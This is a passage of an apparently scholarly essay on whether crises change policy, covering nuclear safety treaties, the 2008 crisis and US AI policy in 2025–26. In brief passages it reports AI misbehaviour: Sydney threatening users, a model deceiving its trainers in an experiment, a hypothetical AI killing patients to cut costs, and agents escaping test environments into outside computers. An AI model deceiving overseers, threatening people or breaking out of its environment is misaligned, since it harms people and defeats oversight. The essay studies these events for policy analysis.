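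A 1986 draft resolution in IAEA records went further, asking countries to consider binding safety standards and raising the possibility that the agency's staff would check whether plants met them. According to *New Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019), governments did not adopt the first major binding convention on nuclear safety until June 1994, after the fall of communism had drawn attention to ageing reactors in eastern Europe. The convention's members were still arguing in 2015 about whether to compel one another to meet specific standards (Hibbs, 2015).

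An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 led to three meltdowns at Fukushima. Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, declared that "business as usual" was impossible. According to Energy Daily, his proposals included compulsory reviews by foreign experts and the inspection of a tenth of the world's nuclear plants within three years. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) reported that the agency weakened its plan in successive drafts that summer. The version members endorsed in September was voluntary. According to Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*, opponents of compulsory outside inspections included the United States, India, China and Pakistan, while Germany, France and Switzerland were among the countries that wanted stricter measures.

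Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 convention to toughen the rules on how countries design and build nuclear plants. Hibbs reports that countries with older reactors, especially the United States, feared they would have to close them. The Japan Times (2015) reports that opponents also argued that national parliaments would take years to ratify an amendment. In February 2015 the convention's members adopted a declaration instead.

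Cross-border harm probably explains some of the difference in outcomes, because fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, whereas Japan suffered most of the damage from Fukushima. The reformers of 2011 were also asking for much more. In 1986 governments promised to warn their neighbours, while Amano and the Swiss wanted them to admit foreign inspectors and perhaps rebuild their plants. Even after Chernobyl, governments took eight years to agree on a safety convention. The clarity of the cause can't explain the difference, and the existence of an international body can't either, since the IAEA existed both times and was backed by more international law in 2011.

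The same division has appeared in AI law without any disaster. California and New York agreed to make developers report serious incidents but dropped the rules that would have stopped a dangerous release. A disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might well produce an international duty to report AI accidents but still leave each government to decide how safe its developers must be.

Counting treaties also misses some large changes. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022, while the United States drew almost the opposite conclusion. Germany had adopted a phase-out about a decade earlier and then postponed it, so the policy was ready. In Hall's terms, giving up nuclear power is probably a larger change than agreeing to report accidents.

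### Two lists of conditions

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) studied the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House paper that called for safety institutes with crisis powers. They found four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective governance. Someone has to frame the event as a shared crisis, or people may treat it as an isolated failure. Authority has to concentrate in officials or experts whom others accept as legitimate. Mandates, forums or emergency procedures have to exist already, since a crisis rarely creates them from scratch. Finally, the most important players need enough common interest to keep the reforms going after the emergency.

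Another comparison, which asked when an AI disaster might lead to a treaty, looked at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. It arrived at five conditions:

- an established institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- solutions that governments can adopt quickly

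Both lists include institutions and incentives, but only the one by Wilkinson and colleagues includes legitimate authority. Both also overlap with Kingdon's model, in which a problem, a solution and favourable politics have to coincide. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, which is a way of having solutions ready, though they do not list ready solutions as a factor.

The lists differ more on harm. Wilkinson and colleagues think durable reform is most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally, as in 2008, so that none of them can blame the others or gain from it. The five conditions require only that the harm crosses borders, which fits Chernobyl much better. The Soviet Union suffered far more than the United States and everybody blamed Moscow, so equal harm may help reform but can't be necessary for it.

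The ozone treaty is the best example of preparation. Chemists suggested in 1974 that CFCs, a family of industrial gases, were destroying ozone, and the industry lobbied against regulation for about ten years. When scientists discovered the hole in 1985, the UN Environment Programme already had a negotiating framework, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had substitutes it expected to sell at a profit. Ronald Reagan's administration disliked regulation but eventually supported a strong treaty. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) contrasts this success with climate change, where the science is also fairly clear but action remains difficult. Replacing a few chemicals was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, and DuPont stood to gain.

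A crisis that seems to change little can still produce a solution that is used after the next one. The Three Mile Island accident led to no treaty, but American nuclear companies responded by founding an institute that inspected their plants and compared their records, which put each company under pressure from the others. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world set up an association on the same model.

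But a ready solution can also remove the pressure for new rules. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, and a researcher stopped the outbreak the day it began by registering a web address. Any hospital could install the patch on its own. A chemical company that gave up CFCs alone would have lost sales to its rivals and barely helped the ozone layer, so it had a reason to want a treaty that bound everyone. AI developers who say they would lose too much by pausing alone are describing a similar problem. If one company can fix the cause of a future accident with a software update, governments will probably let it do so without making new rules.

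### How little a few cases can prove

Both lists rest on a few hand-picked cases. Wilkinson and colleagues chose three that differed in scale and in the type of response. The other comparison used well-documented crises that often come up in discussions of AI. Neither comparison included a systematic search for crises that met the conditions but did not change policy, which would be the most informative cases.

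The researchers also knew how each story ended before they decided which features mattered. Suppose someone checks three crises against four features that have no effect on the outcome, and each feature is as likely to be present as absent. Any one feature has a one in eight chance of matching all three outcomes. The chance that at least one of the four does is

$$1-\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^4\approx 0.41$$

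There is a 41 per cent chance that a supposed condition for success will fit the cases perfectly by coincidence. The real lists of conditions are more plausible than a coincidental match, because researchers can trace how an institution such as the IAEA helped. But they can't tell from the cases which conditions are necessary, or how much each one matters.

It is not obvious which crises changed policy. Wilkinson and colleagues give WannaCry some credit for clarifying what countries should not do in cyberspace, but note that UN experts had developed norms on this as early as 2015. They judge that COVID-19 left little or no durable international architecture. The Pandemic Agreement of 2025, the first binding global treaty on preparing for pandemics, could be a counterexample, though the United States has not joined it.

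A much larger sample shows little sign that disasters lead to reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers floods, storms and other natural disasters in 85 countries, whose governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities meant to reduce disaster risk. It compares the change in these scores between 2007–11 and 2011–15 with the number and severity of disasters in the earlier period, relative to what was normal for each country. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan, for instance, are both rich and had similar exposure by one of these measures, but Chile's average score rose by 0.85 points and Japan's hardly changed.

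Governments may have overrated themselves in these scores, although the researchers checked two countries in more detail. Floods and storms are also familiar, and a country may learn less from its tenth flood than the world would from its first serious AI accident. Still, the study covers countries whether or not their disasters became famous, so it is a useful check on the better-known cases. Most disasters do not seem to change policy much, and the ones people remember may be exceptions.

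### The financial crisis of 2008

Wilkinson and colleagues treat the response to the financial crisis as a success, though they acknowledge that others disagree. Governments made banks hold more capital under the international Basel III rules. The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the G20 countries replaced an existing forum with a stronger Financial Stability Board. Regulators began to score the largest banks, and those above a threshold automatically faced closer supervision and had to hold extra capital.

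In *Paradigms and Paradox*, Blyth (2013) uses the same crisis as an example of a paradigm shift that should have happened but did not. Wilkinson and colleagues cite his article when explaining how a crisis can break down resistance to change, but do not discuss this conclusion.

Blyth is right that there was no third-order change on Hall's definition. Higher capital requirements are a first-order change, and scoring banks by the danger they pose to the system is a second-order one. The goal was still a stable system of mostly private banks, and much the same central banks and finance ministries were in charge. Wilkinson and colleagues are also right that there was a lot of reform. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

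Existing institutions can respond quickly to a crisis because they already have staff, legal powers and contacts abroad. But if they gain authority during the crisis, their way of thinking will probably gain authority too. In Britain in the 1970s, by contrast, the Treasury lost authority, which gave the monetarists a chance to gain influence. Governments that prepare AI safety institutes for a crisis are likely to get a faster response, but they may also make a real change of goals less likely.

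Blyth's main argument is that Hall combined two incompatible accounts of how a paradigm changes. In the first, which Blyth calls "Bayesian" after a rule for updating beliefs, evidence changes people's minds. In the second, which he calls "constructivist", people first have to persuade one another what a crisis means.

Bayes's rule makes the difference easier to see. Let *A* be the theory that financial markets mostly correct themselves, *B* the theory that they are prone to collapse, and *E* a crash:

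$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

Suppose an official thinks *A* is nine times as likely as *B*, and that a crash is ten times as likely if *B* is true than if *A* is. After one crash the odds fall from 9 to 0.9, so the official's confidence in *A* drops from 90 per cent to 47 per cent. A second independent crash would lower it to about 8 per cent. Officials who reason like this will eventually abandon a failing paradigm, even if nobody campaigns against it.

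The constructivist objection concerns the last fraction in the equation. Another official might believe that government meddling in the mortgage market caused the crash, and so consider the crash equally likely under either theory. The fraction is then 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many banks fail. Somebody has to win an argument about what caused the crash before it can change this official's mind.

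Blyth thinks the lack of a paradigm shift after 2008 strengthens the constructivist account, because the evidence was dramatic. His argument is persuasive but not decisive. Officials who were extremely confident in the old theory could have reasoned correctly and still kept it after one crash. They may also have lacked an alternative they considered good enough, and Kuhn thought even scientists keep a troubled paradigm until they have a replacement. Hall's history includes both learning from evidence and persuasion, since inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and politicians and journalists then spent years telling people what that meant. Blyth thinks Hall's theory gets some of its power from trying to combine the two.

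### Warning shots and the Bing chatbot

In AI safety, a "warning shot" is an event that makes a much larger danger believable. It might be a limited disaster, or only a demonstration of what a model can do. Extreme risks from AI sound like science fiction to many politicians, so the hope is that a warning shot would make those risks concrete and give everyone the same reason to act.

In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) thinks this hope is callous and mistaken. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and one victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still listening have begun to debate end-of-life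 care.

The founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, says an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. She had thought for years about whether machines could master language, so ChatGPT convinced her that AI would surpass people in her lifetime, and she left her job and started the group. Hundreds of millions of other people tried ChatGPT without responding this way.

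This is the constructivist account applied to AI, and it fits Schiff's study of American policy documents, in which officials rarely mentioned AI scandals that the press had covered heavily. But Elmore's evidence is mostly her own experience, and she concludes that people should do the sort of campaigning her organisation does. She also complains that safety researchers had all agreed that a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop, but when an Anthropic experiment produced something similar, they argued about what it meant. They probably hadn't all agreed, and it is fair to question how much a contrived experiment proves. Still, if specialists can't agree on what counts as a warning, politicians are unlikely to agree either.

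In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users, including with death or a report to the police. A reply to Elmore's essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern on why this early crisis had so little effect. Sydney could not carry out its threats, so people found them funny and turned them into memes and songs. The executive in charge of Bing treated the chatbot's behaviour as a bug, and Microsoft kept adjusting it until the worst of the behaviour stopped.

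Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot, by definition, comes before anything terrible has happened, so people who think the danger is exaggerated can cite the lack of harm as evidence, while people who think the danger is real see a narrow escape. After an industrial accident, investigators often find several such escapes in the preceding years, each of which had made the next seem more normal.

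The Bing episode may have had some influence. The open letter calling for a pause came out the following month, when Sydney was fresh in people's minds. But GPT-4 had just appeared and ChatGPT was spreading fast, so it is hard to separate Sydney's effect from theirs. No law or treaty followed from Sydney's threats in particular. The threats did no serious harm, no government had an AI safety institute to investigate them, and Microsoft could deal with them alone.

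A real disaster might even lead governments to speed up AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics. They might be right about the defences, which would make the argument hard to resist.

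The kind of harm probably matters as much as the amount. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a panel of regulators and researchers who discussed which shocks might lead to new rules. Simon MacDougall, who introduced the panel, said it was "not always the biggest event that drives new regulation", and that timing, public pressure and media reaction also mattered. Two cyberattacks support this. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and the resulting queues for petrol led the White House to get involved. The panel also discussed harm to children, which the public tolerates least. Even then, Andrew Strait of Britain's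 AI Security Institute warned, causes are hard to prove when a child talks to a chatbot alone.

Some people think governments could act on AI without a disaster. David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory* that politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake. He argues that AI could kill them too, so once they understand this they should treat it like a possible war. He compares it to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had exploded one. He also says concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026.

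His comparison also shows how fear can backfire. Governments that understood what an atomic bomb could do raced to build one. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on the terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz thinks such comparisons are useful for understanding strategy and learning from failed policies, even though the technologies differ greatly. Using them to predict what governments will do is riskier.

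Recent events better support Krueger's view. Britain replaced most of its AI advisers in 2023 without a disaster. Governments also agreed on treaties for Antarctica and outer space before anything had gone badly wrong there. Bracy attributes much of the renewed interest in regulation in 2026 to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of weaknesses in important software. This ability alarmed governments before anyone had used it to cause a catastrophe.

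## Two reversals of United States policy, 2025 and 2026

The United States government changed direction on AI twice in 17 months. In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office and repealed Joe Biden's main order on AI the same day. In June 2026 he signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. An election explains the timing of the first change. The second happened under the same president, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Comparing the two changes can help separate the effect of a new president from that of a new capability, though one case of each can't settle much.

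### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It aimed to promote American leadership in AI while protecting privacy, reducing discrimination by algorithms and dealing with disruption to jobs. Its strictest rule required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10^26 operations and to submit the results of their own safety tests, but they did not need permission to release their models.

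Trump called the rule on test results overly burdensome and bad for innovation, according to CIO Dive. Three days after the repeal, he signed another order. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an instruction to senior officials to end everything the Biden administration had done to regulate advanced models.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and the United States refused to sign the declaration. The speech is clearer evidence of attitudes to catastrophe than the refusal, which is weak evidence because the declaration was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff still had to test models for risks such as cyberattacks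 and biological weapons, but they also had to defend American companies against foreign regulation.

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* followed in July. In passages that Klare quotes, it described "a race to achieve global dominance" and called for dismantling "unnecessary regulatory barriers". In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though New York and Illinois later enacted theirs.

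### A change of goals without an anomaly

If this shift had followed Hall's sequence, failures would have come before January 2025. Supporters of Biden's order believed that the government could monitor the largest models without causing American companies to lose their lead. An anomaly would have been evidence against that belief, such as a developer falling behind foreign rivals because of the reporting rule. There is no sign that this happened. The rule mostly concerned tests that the leading companies already ran, and those companies still had the best models in the world.

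The shock that DeepSeek's R1 caused in Washington can't have prompted the repeal of Biden's order. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform of July 2024, six months before R1 came out. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, and American technology shares did not fall until a week later. R1 probably did help officials to present AI as a race with China.

American voters in 2024 had experienced nothing in AI policy comparable to Britain's economic troubles before 1979, and few based their votes on the issue. Republicans associated AI safety with Biden, as Leicht observed, so repealing his order appealed to them regardless of what it had achieved.

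Even so, the ranking of goals changed more clearly here than in any of the European or British episodes. Biden's order pursued American leadership alongside safety, privacy and workers' interests. The Action Plan put winning the race first and treated many rules as obstacles to it. The main concern also shifted from the harm AI might do to Americans to the possibility that regulation would hold back American AI. The reporting rule is gone too, so this episode has all the parts of a third-order change.

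Biden's policy had hardly become a paradigm before Trump reversed it. Biden's executive order had been in force for less than 15 months, and Trump could revoke it with a signature. Schiff found that before Biden, federal officials had usually put innovation ahead of ethics, so Trump was restoring older priorities at least as much as he was setting new ones. He also kept one of the safety community's tools, CAISI, which went on testing models with companies' consent.

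### Claude Mythos and the order Trump did not sign

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's own makers don't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to a group of trusted partners, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon showed selected companies and agencies a model with similar abilities. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an urgent meeting at which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, discussed Mythos with the heads of large financial firms.

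White House officials were now discussing ideas that had been unthinkable in 2025. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported another plan, for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Officials also wanted to use Anthropic's Mythos, but the government had barred agencies from using the company's products after a dispute about military uses of Claude. The White House was looking for a way around the ban.

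On 6 May the government announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. CAISI already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could now test models from most of the leading American developers. The government later took the announcement down without explaining why.

The White House planned to go further on 21 May. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that it had prepared an order letting the government examine a model for up to 90 days, and had invited AI executives to the signing. Trump decided at the last minute not to sign, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that the order "could have been a blocker".

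### The order of 2 June

Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order with a shorter review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by attributing American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. It then sets up a procedure for examining models before release.

The director of the National Security Agency decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind this threshold are classified. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Officials and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals and power companies can repair their systems early. The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse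 to co-ordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

A developer can decline all of this. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. The clause limits what officials can do under this section, but not their other powers.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, its authority over exports of sensitive technology, to direct Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that another company had apparently warned officials of a way around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The government had just ruled out licensing under one order, but it could still restrict who used a company's products.

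| | Biden's order, 2023 | Unsigned order, May 2026 | Signed order, June 2026 | Senator Warner's bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it compulsory?** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **What does the government get?** | Results of the developer's own tests | Access to the model | Access to the model | Access to the model and a safety plan |
| **How long does it have?** | No fixed review period | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | At least 45 days before release |
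| **Which models?** | Those above 10^26 operations | Those with advanced hacking abilities | Those above a classified hacking threshold | Those of frontier developers |
| **What happened to it?** | Trump repealed it | Trump did not sign it | In force | One senator blocked it |

Trump's June order revives the safety review in a different form, though PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls it "a full circle". Biden's order required companies to hand over information but did not let officials examine the model, whereas Trump's lets them examine it, but only if the company agrees.

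### How much of this Mythos caused

The order's contents are the best evidence that Mythos caused it. Its threshold concerns only hacking, which was what had made Mythos alarming. The order mentions neither the danger of losing control of a model nor biological weapons, which safety researchers had been warning governments about for years. CIO Dive, CSIS and Klare all trace the order to Mythos, and the dates fit.

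The midterm elections due in November 2026 may have made it riskier for Trump to do nothing, but they explain little of what he did. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) names them as one of two causes of the 2026 reversal, along with Mythos. Nearly twice as many voters had negative views of AI as positive ones, and a faction of Trump's own supporters, led by his former adviser Steve Bannon, wanted the government to vet models. But voters were worried about jobs and about data centres near their homes, and an order meant to win them over would presumably have mentioned one or the other. Trump also signed the order with no public ceremony, and in September, seven weeks before the vote, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

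One of the two people who told Axios about the Pentagon testing plan said that officials had been working on it before Mythos was released, which seems to count against Mythos as an explanation. This is an anonymous statement about one plan, which covered models that governments buy, not models that companies release to the public. The statement is still plausible, because CAISI had been testing models for years and Biden's order had contained related ideas. In February, two months before Mythos, the head of a group campaigning for AI safeguards told *The New York Times* that "the political winds have shifted in our direction". He had every reason to say so, but he could not yet cite Mythos.

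These facts fit the multiple streams model. Some officials already favoured pre-release testing, a solution that had not yet been matched to a problem. Mythos gave them a problem that alarmed the Treasury and the banks within weeks. Without Mythos, they might have got only a rule for government purchasing, and got it later.

The other possible cause is the departure of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser, or "czar", and the White House's main advocate of light regulation until he left the post in March. The Week's *AI* repeats the journalist Tina Nguyen's argument that his exit was one of three causes, along with Mythos and the spread of AI rules abroad. Foreign rules are the least convincing of the three, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 without any visible effect on the White House.

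The timing of Sacks's departure may have helped the order to exist, since the draft might never have reached the president's desk if he had still been in office. But he kept his influence, and his absence did not make the order strict. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Trump cancelled the May signing after Sacks became involved. Sacks then secured the 30-day limit and the voluntary terms against people who wanted the review to be compulsory. He and another official also pushed for the clause on licensing.

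Klare also cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. That dispute explains a presidential memorandum of 6 June better than it explains the order of 2 June. The memorandum lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy, and requires rigorous testing of AI that the national security agencies use. Mythos probably determined when Trump signed the order and which danger it addressed. How much he asked of companies in the order depended on the balance of opinion among the people around him, which had changed much less.

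### The agent incidents and the White House Accord

Over the summer several developers disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four such cases reported by Anthropic and lists OpenAI and Meta among the other companies with incidents. Mythos had shown what a person could do with a capable model, but in these cases nobody had asked the models to attack the organisations they got into.

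The incidents were awkward for supporters of self-regulation, because the companies had lost control during their own safety tests. Supporters could reply that the public knew about the incidents only because the companies had reported them. This defence became harder to make in late September, when *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

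Some members of Congress took the incidents as a reason to act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the senators wanted a vote on their bill for a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned of existential risks the week before.

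Government leaders drew the opposite conclusion. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He feared losing America's edge over China. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings had run into "political intransigence in Washington". This reversed the usual roles, since American companies have more often resisted rules than asked for them.

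Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name the administration had just adopted for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
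- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others

The words about models breaking into other systems almost certainly come from the summer's incidents. The accord also covers biological and chemical risks, so it defines the danger more broadly than the June order did.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a text before the White House lunch where companies agreed to it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. Zuckerberg is a clear example of what Khanal and colleagues call a "super policy entrepreneur". Meta had refused to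 sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, and the American alternative he wrote had no penalties and at first no deadlines. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, attended the lunch but did not sign the accord.

Trump described the accord as morally binding. Asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of the administration's new AI task force, had a better argument. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that he believes outside audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. A director who has read an auditor's warning can't easily tell shareholders that all is well. The argument is strongest for companies that sell shares to the public, and OpenAI had just postponed its public offering.

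Some signatories may have been thinking about Congress. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that week that industry leaders were preparing for Democrats to take control. A voluntary pledge could help them argue that a law was unnecessary. Critics had said the same about ethics principles in 2019. The pledge could also serve as a draft for a law, since the accord allows that it may "make sense to codify these steps". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

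### A blocked bill and a set of deadlines

The alternative to the accord failed on the same day. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Warner used a procedure that requires every senator's consent, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz thought the bill gave the board too much authority and that he wanted independent judges to have a role.

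Despite his objection, Cruz said he shared some of the concern about safety and was working with members of both parties on a bill about catastrophic risk. Hawley, another Senate Republican, supported mandatory testing before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation that would have let the federal government block dangerous models but would also have overridden state AI laws. No bill had enough support to pass before the elections.

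The administration followed up its accord in October, when the task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted a charter giving it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

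On 3 December the six companies agreed to deadlines. By the end of the month each is to have an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for the controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have auditors about a year before Illinois requires them. But the pledges remain voluntary, and, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

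### New instruments for the same goal

As soon as Trump signed the June order, observers disagreed about how much it changed US policy. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) described a fundamental shift, and CIO Dive called the order "a striking about-face". The German Marshall Fund considered the shift small but meaningful. CSIS concluded that accelerationists, who want AI to develop quickly with few rules, still "rule the roost". It noted that most major developers already let CAISI test their models, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies.

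Some of this disagreement comes from comparing the order with different things. Compared with the repeal of January 2025, almost any interest in testing looks like a reversal. CSIS found the order timid compared with the licensing idea of a few weeks earlier and with what the public wanted. Answering the five questions separately is more informative than choosing between these two views.

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, July 2025 | Trump, December 2026 |
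|---|---|---|---|
| **What is the problem?** | AI may harm Americans' security, rights and jobs | Regulation may cost America the race with China | The same, and capable models may expose American systems to attack or escape control |
| **Which goals rank first?** | Safety and rights, alongside American leadership | American dominance | American dominance, with more attention to security |
| **Which instruments?** | Compulsory reports and voluntary testing | Removal of rules, and voluntary testing | Wider voluntary testing, promised audits and occasional use of export controls |
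| **How are they set?** | A threshold of 10^26 operations | No general threshold | A classified hacking threshold, 30 days of access and dates for the accord |
| **Who has authority?** | The Commerce Department and AI researchers | Sacks and the technology industry | Security officials, the Treasury, the White House and leading developers |

Since 2025, officials have gained a procedure for examining a model before its release, and by October they had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through a voluntary process at the Commerce Department, according to Curi. In hindsight, CSIS's verdict was therefore slightly too harsh. The new policy tools are weak, however. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review framework, but the framework was still secret in early October, when two Democratic senators asked in a letter how much the industry had influenced it (Gold 2026,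 *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). In June CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time staff, and the main civilian cybersecurity agency had shrunk from 3,400 people to 2,200.

Authority also moved, mostly towards people close to the president. The National Security Agency sets the threshold, and the director of national intelligence leads the task force. CAISI was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) revealed in November that a White House office had asked the center's officials to report to it informally, although the center is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Testers who answer to politicians may find it harder to deliver unwelcome results about a model the president wants released.

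CSIS was right about the goals. On 21 May Trump decided against a longer review because he saw it as a risk to America's lead. In October Kupor still summed up the administration's position as "we need to win". The June restriction on Anthropic's models is the best counterexample, because it hurt an American company for the sake of security. But it applied to foreigners, and countries that think they are in a race ordinarily keep powerful technology away from their rivals.

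Mythos was nevertheless an anomaly for this way of thinking. The Action Plan assumed that the country would be safer if its companies got ahead, but a leading American company then built a system that endangered American banks and hospitals. The administration adapted its ideas to account for this, which was a second-order change. It kept dominance as the goal, redefined security as part of dominance, and added a review that fits poorly with an order praising the absence of regulation.

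James Callaghan's government did much the same with its monetary targets in 1976. In Britain, the anomalies and the borrowed instruments came before an election changed the goals. In the United States, the election changed the goals before any anomaly had appeared, and Mythos later put the new priorities under strain.

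## What a further shift would need

When unemployment rose, Edward Heath, unlike Margaret Thatcher, had no economic theory to fall back on. Politicians who want stricter AI policy may likewise have no theory to fall back on the first time a company warns them that a delay will give China the lead.

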